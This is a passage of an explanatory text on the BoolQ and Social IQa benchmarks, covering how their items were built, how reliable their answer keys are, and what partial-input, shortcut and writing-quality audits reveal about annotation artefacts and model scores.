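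Other answers have gone out of date. One question asks whether there is a Star Wars movie "this year", and the key is "yes", which was true in 2018. Jiang and colleagues report that the key differed from the facts they retrieved on 63.78% of the time-sensitive items. This figure covers only questions whose answers can change, and it is probably too high even for them. Their automated search was right only about 90% of the time. Also, when the key and the current answer differ, any yes-or-no reply must match one of them, yet the published figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B matched neither on at least a fifth of the time-sensitive items. Some of the retrieved facts or the model's replies must therefore have been something other than a plain "yes" or "no", so the 63.78% cannot be the share of answers that have flipped.

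### The results of 2019

The scores in the BoolQ paper are outdated, but they help show what skill the items require. All of the models below were trained on BoolQ's training items. The recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word, had no general language training apart from ready-made representations of single words. Two of the models were first trained on MultiNLI, a set of 392,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

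| Model (2019) | Development set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62.17 | 62.31 |
| Recurrent network | 70.28 | 67.52 |
| Recurrent network, MultiNLI first | 76.15 | 74.24 |
| BERT-large | 78.09 | 76.70 |
| BERT-large, MultiNLI first | 82.20 | 80.43 |

The team trained each model five times and reported the version that did best on the development set, so the development figures are slightly inflated. The recurrent network averaged 69.6% over five runs.

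MultiNLI was a surprising choice of preparation because it has no questions or long passages, and crowd workers wrote its statements in the way that BoolQ was meant to avoid. Yet datasets that look more like BoolQ helped far less. After training on RACE, a large set of reading questions from school exams, the recurrent network scored 68.4% on BoolQ, slightly lower than with no preparation. After training on SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 69.8%, about the same as with no preparation.

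Clark and colleagues think MultiNLI helped more than the other training sources because it includes contradictions. Words like "not" are rare in BoolQ's questions and passages, so the text seldom states the answer "no" outright. A model usually has to infer it from a positive statement that rules out another, as with the taipan and the sea snake. Most of the other sources, and part of BERT's original training, contrast relevant text with irrelevant text. This gives a model little training in distinguishing a passage that contradicts a statement from one about something else.

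To test this idea, the team removed the contradictions from MultiNLI and trained BERT-large again. It scored 78.43% on the development set, almost the same as without any MultiNLI training. The recurrent network's average also fell without the contradictions, from 75.57% to 72.85%, but it fell almost as far, to 72.95%, without the pairs in which one sentence supports the other. Removing the neutral pairs lowered it by less than a point. The benefit may therefore have come from the contrast between support and contradiction, for which a model needs examples of both, rather than from contradictions alone.

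Even the best of these models did not answer the same items correctly each time it was trained. Dzendzik and colleagues trained BERT-large with MultiNLI ten times, using the same settings. Its accuracy averaged 81.4% and hardly changed between runs, but it answered only 71% of the development items correctly in all ten. RoBERTa-large, a later model of similar design, averaged 83.7% but answered only 64% of the items correctly in every run.

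## Social IQa: everyday situations, and how far people agree on the answers

BoolQ's questions came from search engine queries, but people don't type questions like "What will Alex want to do next?" into a search engine. For Social IQa, Sap and colleagues instead paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write the situations, questions and answers, including the wrong answers. Wrong answers written for a dataset often contain annotation artefacts, and the team designed much of its procedure to avoid them. The team also needed people to agree on which answer was right, which is harder for questions about feelings and plans than for science questions.

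### From an event to a question

The situations come from ATOMIC, a collection of about 877,000 short statements on the causes and effects of everyday events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gathered some 24,000 common events from stories, books and other sources, then replaced the people in them with labels such as "PersonX" and details that were too rare with blanks. Workers wrote what probably came before each event, what would probably follow, and how the people involved would feel. For each kind of statement about an event, up to three workers gave up to four answers each.

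One of the events was "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". To turn it into an SIQA item, a worker added a name and filled in the blank, giving "Alex spilled food all over the floor." In the next task, a worker received this sentence with an automatically generated question, "What will Alex want to do next?" The worker had to add 7 to 25 words to the sentence, and here added that Alex had just prepared the food and that it made a huge mess. Workers could also reword the question to make it more specific. They then wrote two right answers and two wrong ones, and "mop up" became the answer key.

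The automatic questions follow the nine kinds of statement in ATOMIC, called inference dimensions. Some concern the person who acts, and others concern anyone else affected. SIQA merges the kinds that differ only in whom they concern, which leaves six types of question.

| SIQA question type | Share of questions | ATOMIC dimensions | Examples from ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | 29% | What X wants to do next; what others want to do next | X calls the police: X wants to explain everything, and others want to send officers |
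| Reactions | 21% | How X feels; how others feel | X pays Y a compliment: X feels good, and Y feels flattered |
| Descriptions | 15% | How people see X | X calls the police: X is responsible |
| Motivations | 12% | Why X did it | X makes Y's coffee: X wanted to be helpful |
| Needs | 23% together with effects | What X had to do first | X makes Y's coffee: X had to put coffee in the filter |
| Effects | 23% together with needs | What happens to X; what happens to others | X makes Y's coffee: X gets thanked. X pays Y a compliment: Y smiles |

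People agree on some of these more easily than others. When Sap and colleagues showed ATOMIC's statements to other workers, the workers accepted 86.2% of them as valid, including 95% of the statements about how X feels but only 78% of the descriptions of X. Whether a person who calls the police is "responsible" depends on who is judging, and SIQA has this kind of question because it was built from ATOMIC.

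### Two kinds of wrong answer

The worker who wrote the right answers also wrote two wrong ones, the handwritten distractors. These were supposed to resemble the right answers in topic, length and style but be subtly wrong, which is hard to do well. In the published item about Alex, the distractors are "taste the food" and "run around in the mess", both presumably handwritten. They are about the spill, but they sound as if somebody made them up just to have a wrong answer.

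The team devised a method called question-switching to produce wrong answers. A worker sees the same situation with a different question and writes two right answers to that question, which then serve as wrong answers to the original one. For Alex, the different question was what she needed to do before this, and one of the answers was "get ready to eat". That is wrong as an answer to what Alex will want to do next, because the meal is on the floor.

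A switched answer should carry fewer stylistic clues because its writer was trying to answer correctly. It describes, in ordinary words, something people really do in that situation, so a model has to connect it with the question to identify it as wrong. BoolQ's makers had a similar idea when they took questions from people who did not know the answers.

Sap and colleagues tested this by comparing the tone of the three kinds of answer. They used a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control), and expressed each difference as an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

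*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The differences between switched and right answers were no larger than a *d* of 0.1, and researchers usually call anything below 0.2 small. For example, *d* is 0.1 if right answers average 0.60 for valence (pleasantness) and switched answers average 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Handwritten distractors differed from right answers much more in valence and dominance, though not in arousal.

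The evidence on tone supports question-switching. Length is also a weak clue, since right answers in the training set average 3.65 tokens and wrong ones 3.58. But a model can use clues that a dictionary of tone would miss, and the dataset still contains handwritten distractors. BERT-large scored above chance when it was given only the answer options, so some clues remained.

Each question now had four wrong answers, and the team needed two. It picked one of the right answers at random as the key and kept the two wrong answers that the key implied least. If the key is "mop up", for example, "clean the floor" would be a bad distractor, because anyone who mops up is cleaning the floor. Removing such options prevents an item from having the same right answer twice, but it can still have two different right answers, because someone can feel both proud and relieved although neither feeling implies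 the other.

### Votes and filters

Three workers then answered each training question, with a Cohen's κ of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the development and test items, the team added another vote with five workers and discarded every question without a majority for one answer. An item could still pass if two of the five workers chose a distractor.

Finally, Sap and colleagues used a neural network that looks for stylistic clues to find the easier development and test items, and removed them. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting artefacts. It may also have left a larger share of items with doubtful keys, because a program that looks for clues will rarely find those items easy. The team did not report how many items it removed or whether the share of doubtful keys rose.

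The finished dataset has 37,588 items, split into 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. All items based on the same ATOMIC event are in the same split, so a test situation cannot appear in training with only the names changed.

New workers' answers matched the answer key 86.9% of the time on 900 development items and 84.4% on 900 test items. Each figure has a margin of error of a little over two points, so the difference may be due to chance.

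The answer key is itself a majority opinion, so a person who disagrees with it about how Robin would feel has not necessarily made a mistake. These figures therefore don't mean that people misunderstand one everyday situation in seven. A model that is good at predicting majority opinion could also score higher than a typical person without understanding people better.

### BERT's mistakes of time and person

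When SIQA came out in 2019, models scored far below this level. BERT-large did best at 64.5%, just ahead of a BERT model a third of its size (63.1%) and OpenAI's first GPT model (63.0%). BERT-large improved with more training items, but more slowly after about 20,000. From this trend, Sap and colleagues estimated that it would need nearly a million items to pass 80%.

BERT tended to choose wrong answers that fit a different moment or a different person. In one item, Remy gives a concierge called Skylar her account details to check into a hotel, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. BERT chose "arrive at a hotel", which Remy must already have done, over "get the key from Skylar". In another, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling although Aubrey is older and stronger. The question is how Alex feels, and BERT chose "ashamed", which suits Aubrey.

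Both answers fit the situation but belong to another question, as question-switched distractors do. BERT had apparently learned which phrases go with hotels and lost contests but didn't reliably track when things happen and to whom. Sap and colleagues similarly suggested that the model might be relying on word associations. But a handful of chosen examples can't show how common such mistakes were.

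BERT did relatively well on questions about motivations and worse on questions about wants and descriptions. The paper's main text lists questions about effects among the difficult types, but a figure caption lists them among the easy ones. The survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) repeats the caption's version.

### Theory of mind or everyday knowledge

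Sap and colleagues present SIQA as a test of social and emotional intelligence and connect it with theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, motives and needs. Bhargava and Ng use SIQA as their representative benchmark for social reasoning, which they say involves modelling the mental states of others.

Some of the evidence supports this description. Questions about wants, reactions and motivations, which all concern a person's mental state, make up 62% of the dataset. The arm-wrestling item also requires a reader to distinguish between two people's feelings.

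Psychologists usually test theory of mind with false beliefs. For example, Nadia leaves her keys in a drawer, and while she is out her brother moves them to a shelf. To predict that she will look in the drawer first, one has to separate what she believes from what is true. None of ATOMIC's nine dimensions covers what a person believes, so SIQA has no question type for false beliefs.

The way workers produced the material also suggests that the benchmark tests a more modest skill. ATOMIC's workers described what "PersonX" would typically need or probably want, with no information about who PersonX was. The names in SIQA give almost as little information. A reader can answer that Alex will mop up after a spill without thinking about Alex in particular, because most people would do the same. Description questions, another 15% of the total, ask how an observer would judge someone, and questions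 about needs often concern practical steps such as putting coffee in a filter.

SIQA therefore seems to test mostly whether a model knows how people usually act and feel, and whether it can apply this to the right person at the right time. A system that talks to people needs this social knowledge, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can follow the thoughts of a person who is mistaken, unusual or lying.

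An experiment by Sap and colleagues fits this reading. They fine-tuned BERT-large on COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about the causes and effects of everyday events, and its accuracy averaged 75.0% over several runs. When they trained it on SIQA first, the average rose to 80.1%. Training first on SWAG, another commonsense dataset of similar size, raised it only to 76.2%. BERT had evidently learned something about causes and effects from SIQA, and not only the quirks of its answer options.

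### Rating the answers one at a time

ATOMIC's makers expected each question to have several good answers and treated the workers' statements as a range of likely ones, but SIQA has to record one option as correct. Choosing a single correct answer is a problem for any test of common sense, because people seldom agree completely even on simple claims. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), 2,046 people rated everyday statements, with about 23 people per statement. Of those who saw the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed.

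The main study of SIQA's answer key is *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, by Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024). They argued that the correct option should be the one people find most plausible, and that people should be able to judge how plausible an option is without seeing the others. They took 125 development items from SIQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which tests general common sense.

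Each rater saw a situation, a question and a single answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 5: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely or very likely. Five people rated each answer, giving 1,875 ratings for SIQA. No one rated more than one answer to the same question, so raters could not compare the answers.

In one item, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel as a result. The ratings were as follows.

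| Option | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average but is not the answer in the key. Someone who passes a test on the second attempt could easily feel all three, and the situation gives no reason to prefer one. A model that chooses "proud" is marked wrong, although its answer shows no misunderstanding of the situation.

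The same item also shows how much the ratings can depend on one person. "Relieved" scored 0.6 points lower than "proud" because one person gave it a 2. If that person had given it a 5, the two options would have tied at 4.8.

The option rated most plausible differed from the key in 28 of the 125 SIQA items (22.4%). Most of these differences in rating must have been small. Over all 125 items, the key averaged 3.86 and the top-rated option 3.98. The key was the top-rated option in the other 97 items, so the 0.12 difference comes entirely from these 28, where the key was rated about half a point lower on average. Summed over the five raters, that is less than three points per item.

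Palta and colleagues also inspected the 28 mismatched items by hand and compared them with 28 of the others. They found problems in nearly all of the mismatched items and few of the others. The two most common problems were ambiguity and options that did not fit the question.

In one ambiguous item, Robin changes Aubrey, who is a mess, into clean clothes. The question is how to describe Robin, and the options include "a kind caretaker" and "a reliable friend". The right choice depends on whether Aubrey is a small child or a drunk adult, which the situation doesn't specify.

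In another item, Riley looks at Jesse's new haircut, and the question is what will happen to Jesse. The options are to compliment Jesse, to go for a haircut and to see the haircut. None of these can happen to Jesse. Two sound like answers about Riley, and the other sounds like an answer about what Jesse did earlier. This mismatch may well be a side effect of question-switching, which supplies answers to other questions that may not suit this one.

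The worst items have no good option. In one that passed three rounds of writing and voting, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster".

Some of the verdicts are too strict. In one item, Remy happily answers a silly question and the reader has to say why. Palta and colleagues call this item incoherent, but "have fun" seems a good reason. They also made these judgements themselves, so the comparison shows that the mismatched items are worse on the whole but doesn't give a reliable count of the bad ones.

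### Why 22.4% is not an error rate

Palta and colleagues call the 28 items "plausibly problematic". They do not claim that more than a fifth of SIQA's answer keys are wrong, and their other results show why the distinction matters.

For one thing, the raters often disagreed with one another. Palta and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

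Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. For the isolated ratings on SIQA it was 0.46, compared with 0.64 on CommonsenseQA. An average of five such ratings is imprecise, so comparing the averages for three options will sometimes rank the wrong option highest, even when the answer key is correct.

Rating an answer alone is also a different task from choosing among three. A rater who sees only "relieved" has to decide how likely relief is after a retaken test, and may not think of pride, whereas a test-taker sees both options and can compare them. An option may also be a poor answer in itself but clearly the best of the three. "Boastful" is an odd word for how Alex feels after winning at arm wrestling, but the other options are "ashamed" and a remark about needing more practice.

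Palta and colleagues also gave this second task to new participants, who saw the whole item and chose the best option. Five people voted on each item, and five more if no option led by at least two votes. Alpha rose to 0.66, though the comparison with 0.46 is only rough because ratings and choices are different kinds of data. The new majority's choice matched the answer key in more than 87% of cases.

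The researchers then compared these votes with the answers of nine language models, which also saw all the options. They used 10 of the 125 items as worked examples for the models, which left 26 mismatched items and 89 others. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched SIQA's key.

| Who answered (2024) | 26 mismatched items | 89 other items |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 71.2 | 94.4 |
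| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 89.9 |
| Average of nine models | 53.8 | 84.1 |

Even on the mismatched items, the human majority usually chose the keyed answer. It chose a different answer on seven or eight of the 26 mismatched items and on five of the other 89, about 11% of all the items. The 11% figure is a better guide to the number of doubtful keys than 22.4%, because these people did the same task as a test-taker.

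The share of answer keys that are clearly wrong is probably below 11%, because small panels can differ by chance. If 60% of people prefer one option and 40% another, a panel of five will choose the less popular option by majority about 32% of the time. Two separate panels of five will then disagree on 43% of such items, even though nobody has made an error. If 90% of people prefer the same option, two panels will disagree less than 2% of the time. A mismatch between an old vote and a new one therefore mostly indicates that opinion is divided.

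The models' results support the view that the mismatched items are different, but they don't show why. GPT-4 matched the key on 80 of the 89 items but only 14 of the 26, a fall of 36 percentage points. The human majority's score fell by 23 points. Palta and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the 26 items have underlying problems and are not merely difficult. But with so few items, a single answer changes a score by almost four points. The nine models' scores on these items ranged from 38.5% to 73.1%, and the best model, the nine-billion-parameter Yi 9B, did slightly better than the human majority.

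In this small sample, a bad key explains few of the points GPT-4 lost, because most of its answers that differed from the key also differed from what people chose. It matched the new human vote on 59.6% of the mismatched items, only one or two items more than it matched the key.

Ratings of answers judged in isolation are easy to shift. In the later study *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against answers to 50 of the same SIQA items. The arguments pointed out circumstances that might apply but added no facts to the situation. New raters who read an argument against the keyed answer gave it 2.72 on average, 1.39 points less than the original raters had. Distractors without any argument had averaged about 2.3, so a few sentences made the right answer seem almost as implausible as a wrong one.

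Arguments in favor of an answer raised the ratings of distractors by 0.47 points but lowered those of keyed answers by 0.26. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. A rating depends heavily on what the rater has in mind. Five people who see an answer alone may imagine five different versions of the situation, which helps explain why their ratings of SIQA's options agreed so poorly.

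All the raters in the 2024 study lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree. People elsewhere might disagree with the answer key more often, or about different items. Cultures differ in what guests want to do after dinner, for example, or how people feel when a friend pays the bill, and SIQA's items contain no clues about where their situations take place.

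### Later audits

Nobody seems to have rechecked SIQA's whole answer key since. That would require new votes from many people on each of the nearly 2,000 development items, and Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on 250 questions.

Other commonsense benchmarks have been checked more closely. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine all 10,042 development items of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. The model labelled 1.1% of the items as having a better answer than the one marked correct, and 8.0% as having more than one correct option. The same distinction is useful for SIQA, where the Ash item has three good answers and the Skylar item has none. Chizhov and colleagues also checked several other benchmarks, but not SIQA.

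*BenchMarker*, an audit by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), used language models to check 1,000 SIQA items against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exam questions. They sampled the items from the development set because the test answers are not public. Under the rules, a question should be clear, have one best answer, offer plausible wrong options and contain no unnecessary text. The audit looks for bad writing and exploitable clues, so it does not show how many items have the wrong answer marked as correct.

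By this standard, almost all of SIQA is badly written. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 79% on items that broke two or more rules, 97% on the other items, and about 80% on the whole sample. These averages imply that roughly nine in ten or more of the sampled items broke at least two rules.

Some of the rules suit school exams better than they suit SIQA. Balepur and colleagues give an SIQA item as an example of unnecessary text. In it, Alex takes Sasha's daughter to the playground, and there is a further sentence about the two being good friends in the same class. Such a sentence would waste a pupil's time in an exam, but SIQA's workers had to add detail to each event, and telling which details matter is part of the skill. The judging was also imperfect, as even the best single model's judgments about whether an item broke a rule agreed only moderately with those of human annotators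 (a κ of 0.53 over all the datasets).

The gap between 79% and 97% is still large. Balepur and colleagues think badly written questions mislead models and lower their scores, so part of what looks like a lack of common sense is trouble with unclear wording. This is plausible for items like the one about Jesse's haircut. But the well-written items may also describe simpler situations, and the sample probably had no more than 100 of them. Separating the two explanations would require rewriting the unclear items without changing the situations, then testing the same models again.

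## What models score when part of the item is hidden or changed

An item's wording can lower a model's score by being unclear or raise it by hinting at the answer. Partial-input tests check for such hints by making a model answer without the question, the passage or the situation. Sap and colleagues ran these tests on SIQA, and Clark and colleagues ran them on BoolQ, when they released the benchmarks in 2019. Both teams used BERT-large and the development items.

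| Benchmark and floor | What BERT-large saw (2019) | Accuracy (%) | Points above the floor | Share of the full lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA, 33.3 (chance) | whole item | 66.0 | 32.7 | 100% |
| SIQA | question and options | 52.7 | 19.4 | 59% |
| SIQA | situation and options | 52.1 | 18.8 | 57% |
| SIQA | options alone | 45.5 | 12.2 | 37% |
| BoolQ, 62.2 (always "yes") | whole item | 76.9 | 14.7 | 100% |
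| BoolQ | passage alone | 66.7 | 4.6 | 31% |
| BoolQ | question alone | 64.5 | 2.3 | 16% |

The last column shows the share of the model's lead over the floor that remained when part of the item was missing. BoolQ's full score is an average over five training runs. Using the best run's score of 78.1% instead would make BoolQ's two shares 29% and 15%.

Models gain fairly little on BoolQ when they see only part of the item. Seeing only the question added 2.3 points, not much more than the margin of error for 3,270 items (about 1.6 points). Seeing only the passage added twice as much, which is odd, since a passage about the San Jose Sharks could go with many different questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that plain factual passages, such as the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, tend to go with "yes". If so, the clue comes from the kinds of question people ask and the paragraphs that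 happen to answer them, not from anyone writing it into the data.

### Why the shares cannot be added up

On Social IQa, BERT-large kept 59% of its lead when the situation was hidden and 57% when the question was hidden. These shares add up to 116% because both inputs included the answer options.

Adding the shares is no more reliable when the inputs have no text in common. Suppose half the passages in a yes/no benchmark report that a bridge is open and half that it is closed, while half the questions ask whether it is open and half whether it is closed. A model that sees both parts can score 100%, but a model that sees only one scores 50%, so neither part alone preserves any of the lead. If every passage and every question instead contained enough to reveal the answer, each part alone would preserve the whole lead. BoolQ's shares of 31% and 16% therefore don't imply that the other 53% came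 from reading.

The scores also don't show whether the model answered the same items correctly each time. BERT-large answered 45.5% of the SIQA items correctly when given only the options and 66.0% when given the full item. It could have answered anywhere from 11.5% to 45.5% of the items correctly both times.

A more useful calculation starts from the options-only score and measures what each missing part adds. On SIQA, the situation adds 6.6 points and the question adds 7.2, a total of 13.8, but restoring both adds 20.5. On BoolQ, the question and the passage also add more together than separately, 14.7 points compared with 6.9.

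### The leak in SIQA

Sap and colleagues concluded that a model has to reason over both the situation and the question. BERT-large's score fell by 20.5 points when both were hidden, which supports this conclusion for its full score. But the model still scored 45.5%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so the answer choices alone contain some clues to which one is correct.

One can estimate the size of the leak by imagining that some items give the answer away completely and the rest not at all. The share of giveaway items would then be

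(45.5 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) ≈ 18%

In reality the clues are probably weaker and spread over more items.

Repeated answers probably explain little of the leak. Each right answer appears 1.4 times on average in the training set and each wrong answer 1.5 times, so repetition usually gave the model little to learn from. The handwritten wrong answers are a more likely source, because they differ in tone from the right answers.

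Question-switching may have added a clue of its own. In one item, Kai hands back a computer after using it to buy something online, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. The options are "wait for the package", "wait for the computer" and "wanted to save money on shipping". The last option is in the past tense and explains a motive, so anyone who sees only the options can tell that it doesn't belong with the other two.

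Models may also use some social knowledge to pick the answer from the options alone. Hardly anyone wants to "run around in the mess" in any situation, so a model that has learned this can rule out that option without seeing the rest of the item. An options-only score therefore reflects such knowledge as well as the artefacts.

### Large models without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether prompted models drop to chance when the question is missing, as might be expected of models that see only a few solved examples. They tested four open models, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B. Each prompt gave up to 25 solved examples with lettered options and no question, followed by the item to be answered in the same form.

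The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases across HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and ARC. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, without seeing the text it was supposed to continue. The ARC items were the 1,165 Challenge questions with exactly four options, so none of the scores are for ARC-Easy.

The researchers then checked one possible explanation, that the models had memorised the test. They kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the right answer, left them blank or removed them, so that a model could find the right letter only by remembering it. The models beat the baseline in just one case, and only barely. This is good evidence that they had not memorised the letters, but it doesn't rule out that they had memorised the wording of the answers, because that would not have helped them find the letter.

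The models might also have found certain options likely whatever the question was. To measure this, the researchers showed one option at a time and had the model label it true or false. They converted the labels into a score that can be compared with ordinary accuracy:

- If the model accepted *m* options including the right one, it scored 1/*m*, as if it had guessed among them.
- If it accepted only wrong options, it scored 0.
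- If it accepted none, it scored 1/4.

On ARC-Challenge, the models did worse this way than when they saw the four options together, so they must have gained something by comparing the options.

Comparing the options can reveal what the question was about. If they are "pressure", "speed", "humidity" and "temperature", the question is probably about weather or measuring instruments. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC-Challenge this worked about as well as answering from the options directly, and the two methods tended to succeed on the same items, though far from always (κ between 0.28 and 0.38).

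They also read some of the questions Llama 2 had written. Of 50 that it wrote before choosing the right answer, 43 were answerable, and 18 of those matched the original in meaning. One original question describes loggers who plant no new trees and asks how this might affect people who need boards. Llama 2's version asks what will happen if demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low. Of another 50 that it wrote before choosing a wrong answer, none matched the original.

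In a final experiment, Balepur and colleagues compared prompting with training by fine-tuning T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC-Challenge. They infer that the large models succeeded on ARC because of what they had learned in general training, not because of statistical quirks in the dataset. This is plausible, but T5 may have had too few examples to find a subtle pattern, since the whole Challenge set has only 2,590 items.

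### Shortcut or reconstructed question

If a model works out the question from the options and then answers it, it has used knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into BenchMarker, the 2026 tool with which they also audited SIQA's writing. It uses three reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The check for shortcuts works as follows:

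1. Each model sees only the options, reasons step by step and picks one.
2. It then guesses what the hidden question was.
3. A language model acting as judge decides whether the guess means the same as the real question.
4. The item counts as having a shortcut if the answer was right but the guessed question was wrong. The tool settles disagreements among the three models by majority vote.

In one example, the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut, or because it is the only item that belongs in a recycling bin, which is what the question asks about.

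The table gives results for up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. The paper's list of benchmarks includes "ARC" without specifying a set, so the ARC figures could be for Easy, Challenge or both.

| Result (%) | ARC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chance score | about 25 | 33.3 |
| Items solved from the options alone | 55 | 52 |
| Items with a shortcut | 6 | 23 |
| Ten models' average on items with a shortcut, seeing the whole item | 85 | 80 |
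| Ten models' average on the other items, seeing the whole item | 88 | 80 |

On ARC, the models solved more than half of the items from the answer options alone, but in about nine cases out of ten they had also inferred the question. The options-only score would therefore greatly overstate the number of faulty items.

SIQA looks worse, partly because the models had more to reconstruct. They saw neither the situation nor the question, and three short phrases about mopping, tasting and running give fewer clues than four scientific terms. The rate varied by model, from 22% with GPT-5 to 34% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SIQA, and from 5% to 15% on ARC.

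To check the tool, people compared guessed questions with the real ones for 271 items. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with them 82% of the time (κ = 0.61), while a judge that never found a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. GPT-5 is therefore reasonably good at recognising when a guessed question matches the real one. But when a model chose the right answer and guessed the wrong question, the check did not test whether the answer came from a clue in the options.

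The result may have come from luck. A program that guesses at random can't reconstruct any questions, so each of its correct guesses would count as a shortcut. Even if SIQA were flawless, about a third of its items would be counted as having shortcuts.

If the three models worked out the question for 29% of the SIQA items (52% minus 23%) and guessed blindly on the other 71%, they would guess right on about 24% of all the items, almost exactly the reported shortcut rate of 23%. That rate is therefore no evidence that SIQA's options contain clues these models could use. BERT-large's 45.5% is better evidence of artefacts, because that model was trained on SIQA and could have learned them there.

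### Badly written items

The audit checked items against 19 writing rules. ARC items broke 8% of the rules on average, or one to two each, while SIQA items broke 26%, or about five each. The share of items that broke at least two rules was 43% on ARC and 95% on SIQA, so the SIQA sample contained only about 50 well-written items.

The preprint of the audit by Balepur and colleagues breaks the results down by rule. The table shows seven of the rules and the percentage of items that broke each.

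| Problem | ARC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is not needed to answer | 43.2 | 80.5 |
| Question not fully stated before the options | 6.2 | 76.6 |
| Unclear or ambiguous wording | 3.2 | 56.1 |
| Options of unequal length or detail | 6.2 | 45.0 |
| Options that give a logical cue to the answer | 6.0 | 40.8 |
| Implausible distractors | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| No single best answer | 6.4 | 31.8 |

Exam writers evidently do better than crowd workers, but some of the SIQA figures are hard to take literally. Every SIQA item has a question before its options, so it is strange that 77% supposedly fail to state it. The judge may have objected that "What will Alex want to do next?" has many possible answers. Options of unequal length help a test-taker only if the right one tends to be longer or shorter, and in SIQA right and wrong options have almost the same average length. The 31.8% of items without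 a single best answer is also well above the roughly 11% on which a new human majority disagreed with the key, but people can agree on a favorite even when a second answer would be acceptable.

The judges were less reliable on exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with human labels (κ) was 0.33 on a separate set of higher-education questions, compared with 0.53 on questions from language-model benchmarks. ARC's questions also come from exams, though for younger pupils, so its low rates may be less reliable too.

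Bad writing made little difference to scores on ARC. The ten models averaged 86% on items that broke two or more rules and 89% on the rest, a much smaller gap than on SIQA.

Badly written items could also affect rankings. When all 12 benchmarks in the audit were pooled, GPT-5 came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items that broke two or more rules, Gemini moved up to first and Claude dropped to fourth. Random samples of the same size changed the order less, and removing the items with shortcuts didn't change it. These rankings are weak evidence about SIQA in particular, because so few of its items were left after the badly written ones were removed.

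### Changing an item instead of hiding part of it

A model may respond oddly to an incomplete item because the input is unusual. An alternative is to keep the item complete but make a small change that reverses the answer. A group of such items is called a contrast set.

In the hockey item from BoolQ, for example, one could edit the passage to say that the Sharks won their only final, against the Pittsburgh Penguins. The answer to whether the Sharks have won a Stanley Cup would change from "no" to "yes". A model that relies on the question alone would give the same answer both times and get one of the two right. Over many such pairs it would score 50%, and so would a program that always answers "yes", which scores 62% on the original items.

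Evaluators can also use a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right. Random guessing gets both right in 25% of pairs, and a model that ignores the edited part never does. A model with 80% accuracy on single items could get from 60% to 80% of pairs right, depending on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

The edited BoolQ questions that Khashabi and colleagues published in 2020 can be used for tests of this kind. However, unlike the people who typed BoolQ's questions, the editor knows the answer, so the edits can introduce new artefacts. An edited passage may also contradict the facts. If a passage were changed to say that the Sharks had won the cup, a model that answered that they never have would be factually right but would not match the passage. It is fair to mark that answer wrong in a reading test, but the mistake would not show that the model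 had used an artefact.

SIQA's question-switching could produce contrast sets with almost no extra work. If the question about Alex were changed to what she needed to do before the spill, the distractor "get ready to eat" would become the correct answer, while the situation and the options stayed the same. A model that ignored the question would get at least one of the two versions wrong.

### From a clue to an inflated score

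Even if models can answer a benchmark's items without the question, several other things have to be true before we can conclude that its scores are too high. Critics often draw that conclusion directly.

The success has to come from a clue, not from relevant knowledge. On ARC it mostly doesn't, since the models usually worked out the hidden question. But a model that has picked an answer for a bad reason can still write a sensible question to go with it, so a matching question doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the answer.

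The model also has to use the clue when it sees the whole item. A partial-input test can't show whether it does, because the test removes the information that the model would otherwise use. BERT-large may have learned to look for odd phrasing only because it had no better information, and it might have ignored the phrasing if it had read about the spilled food.

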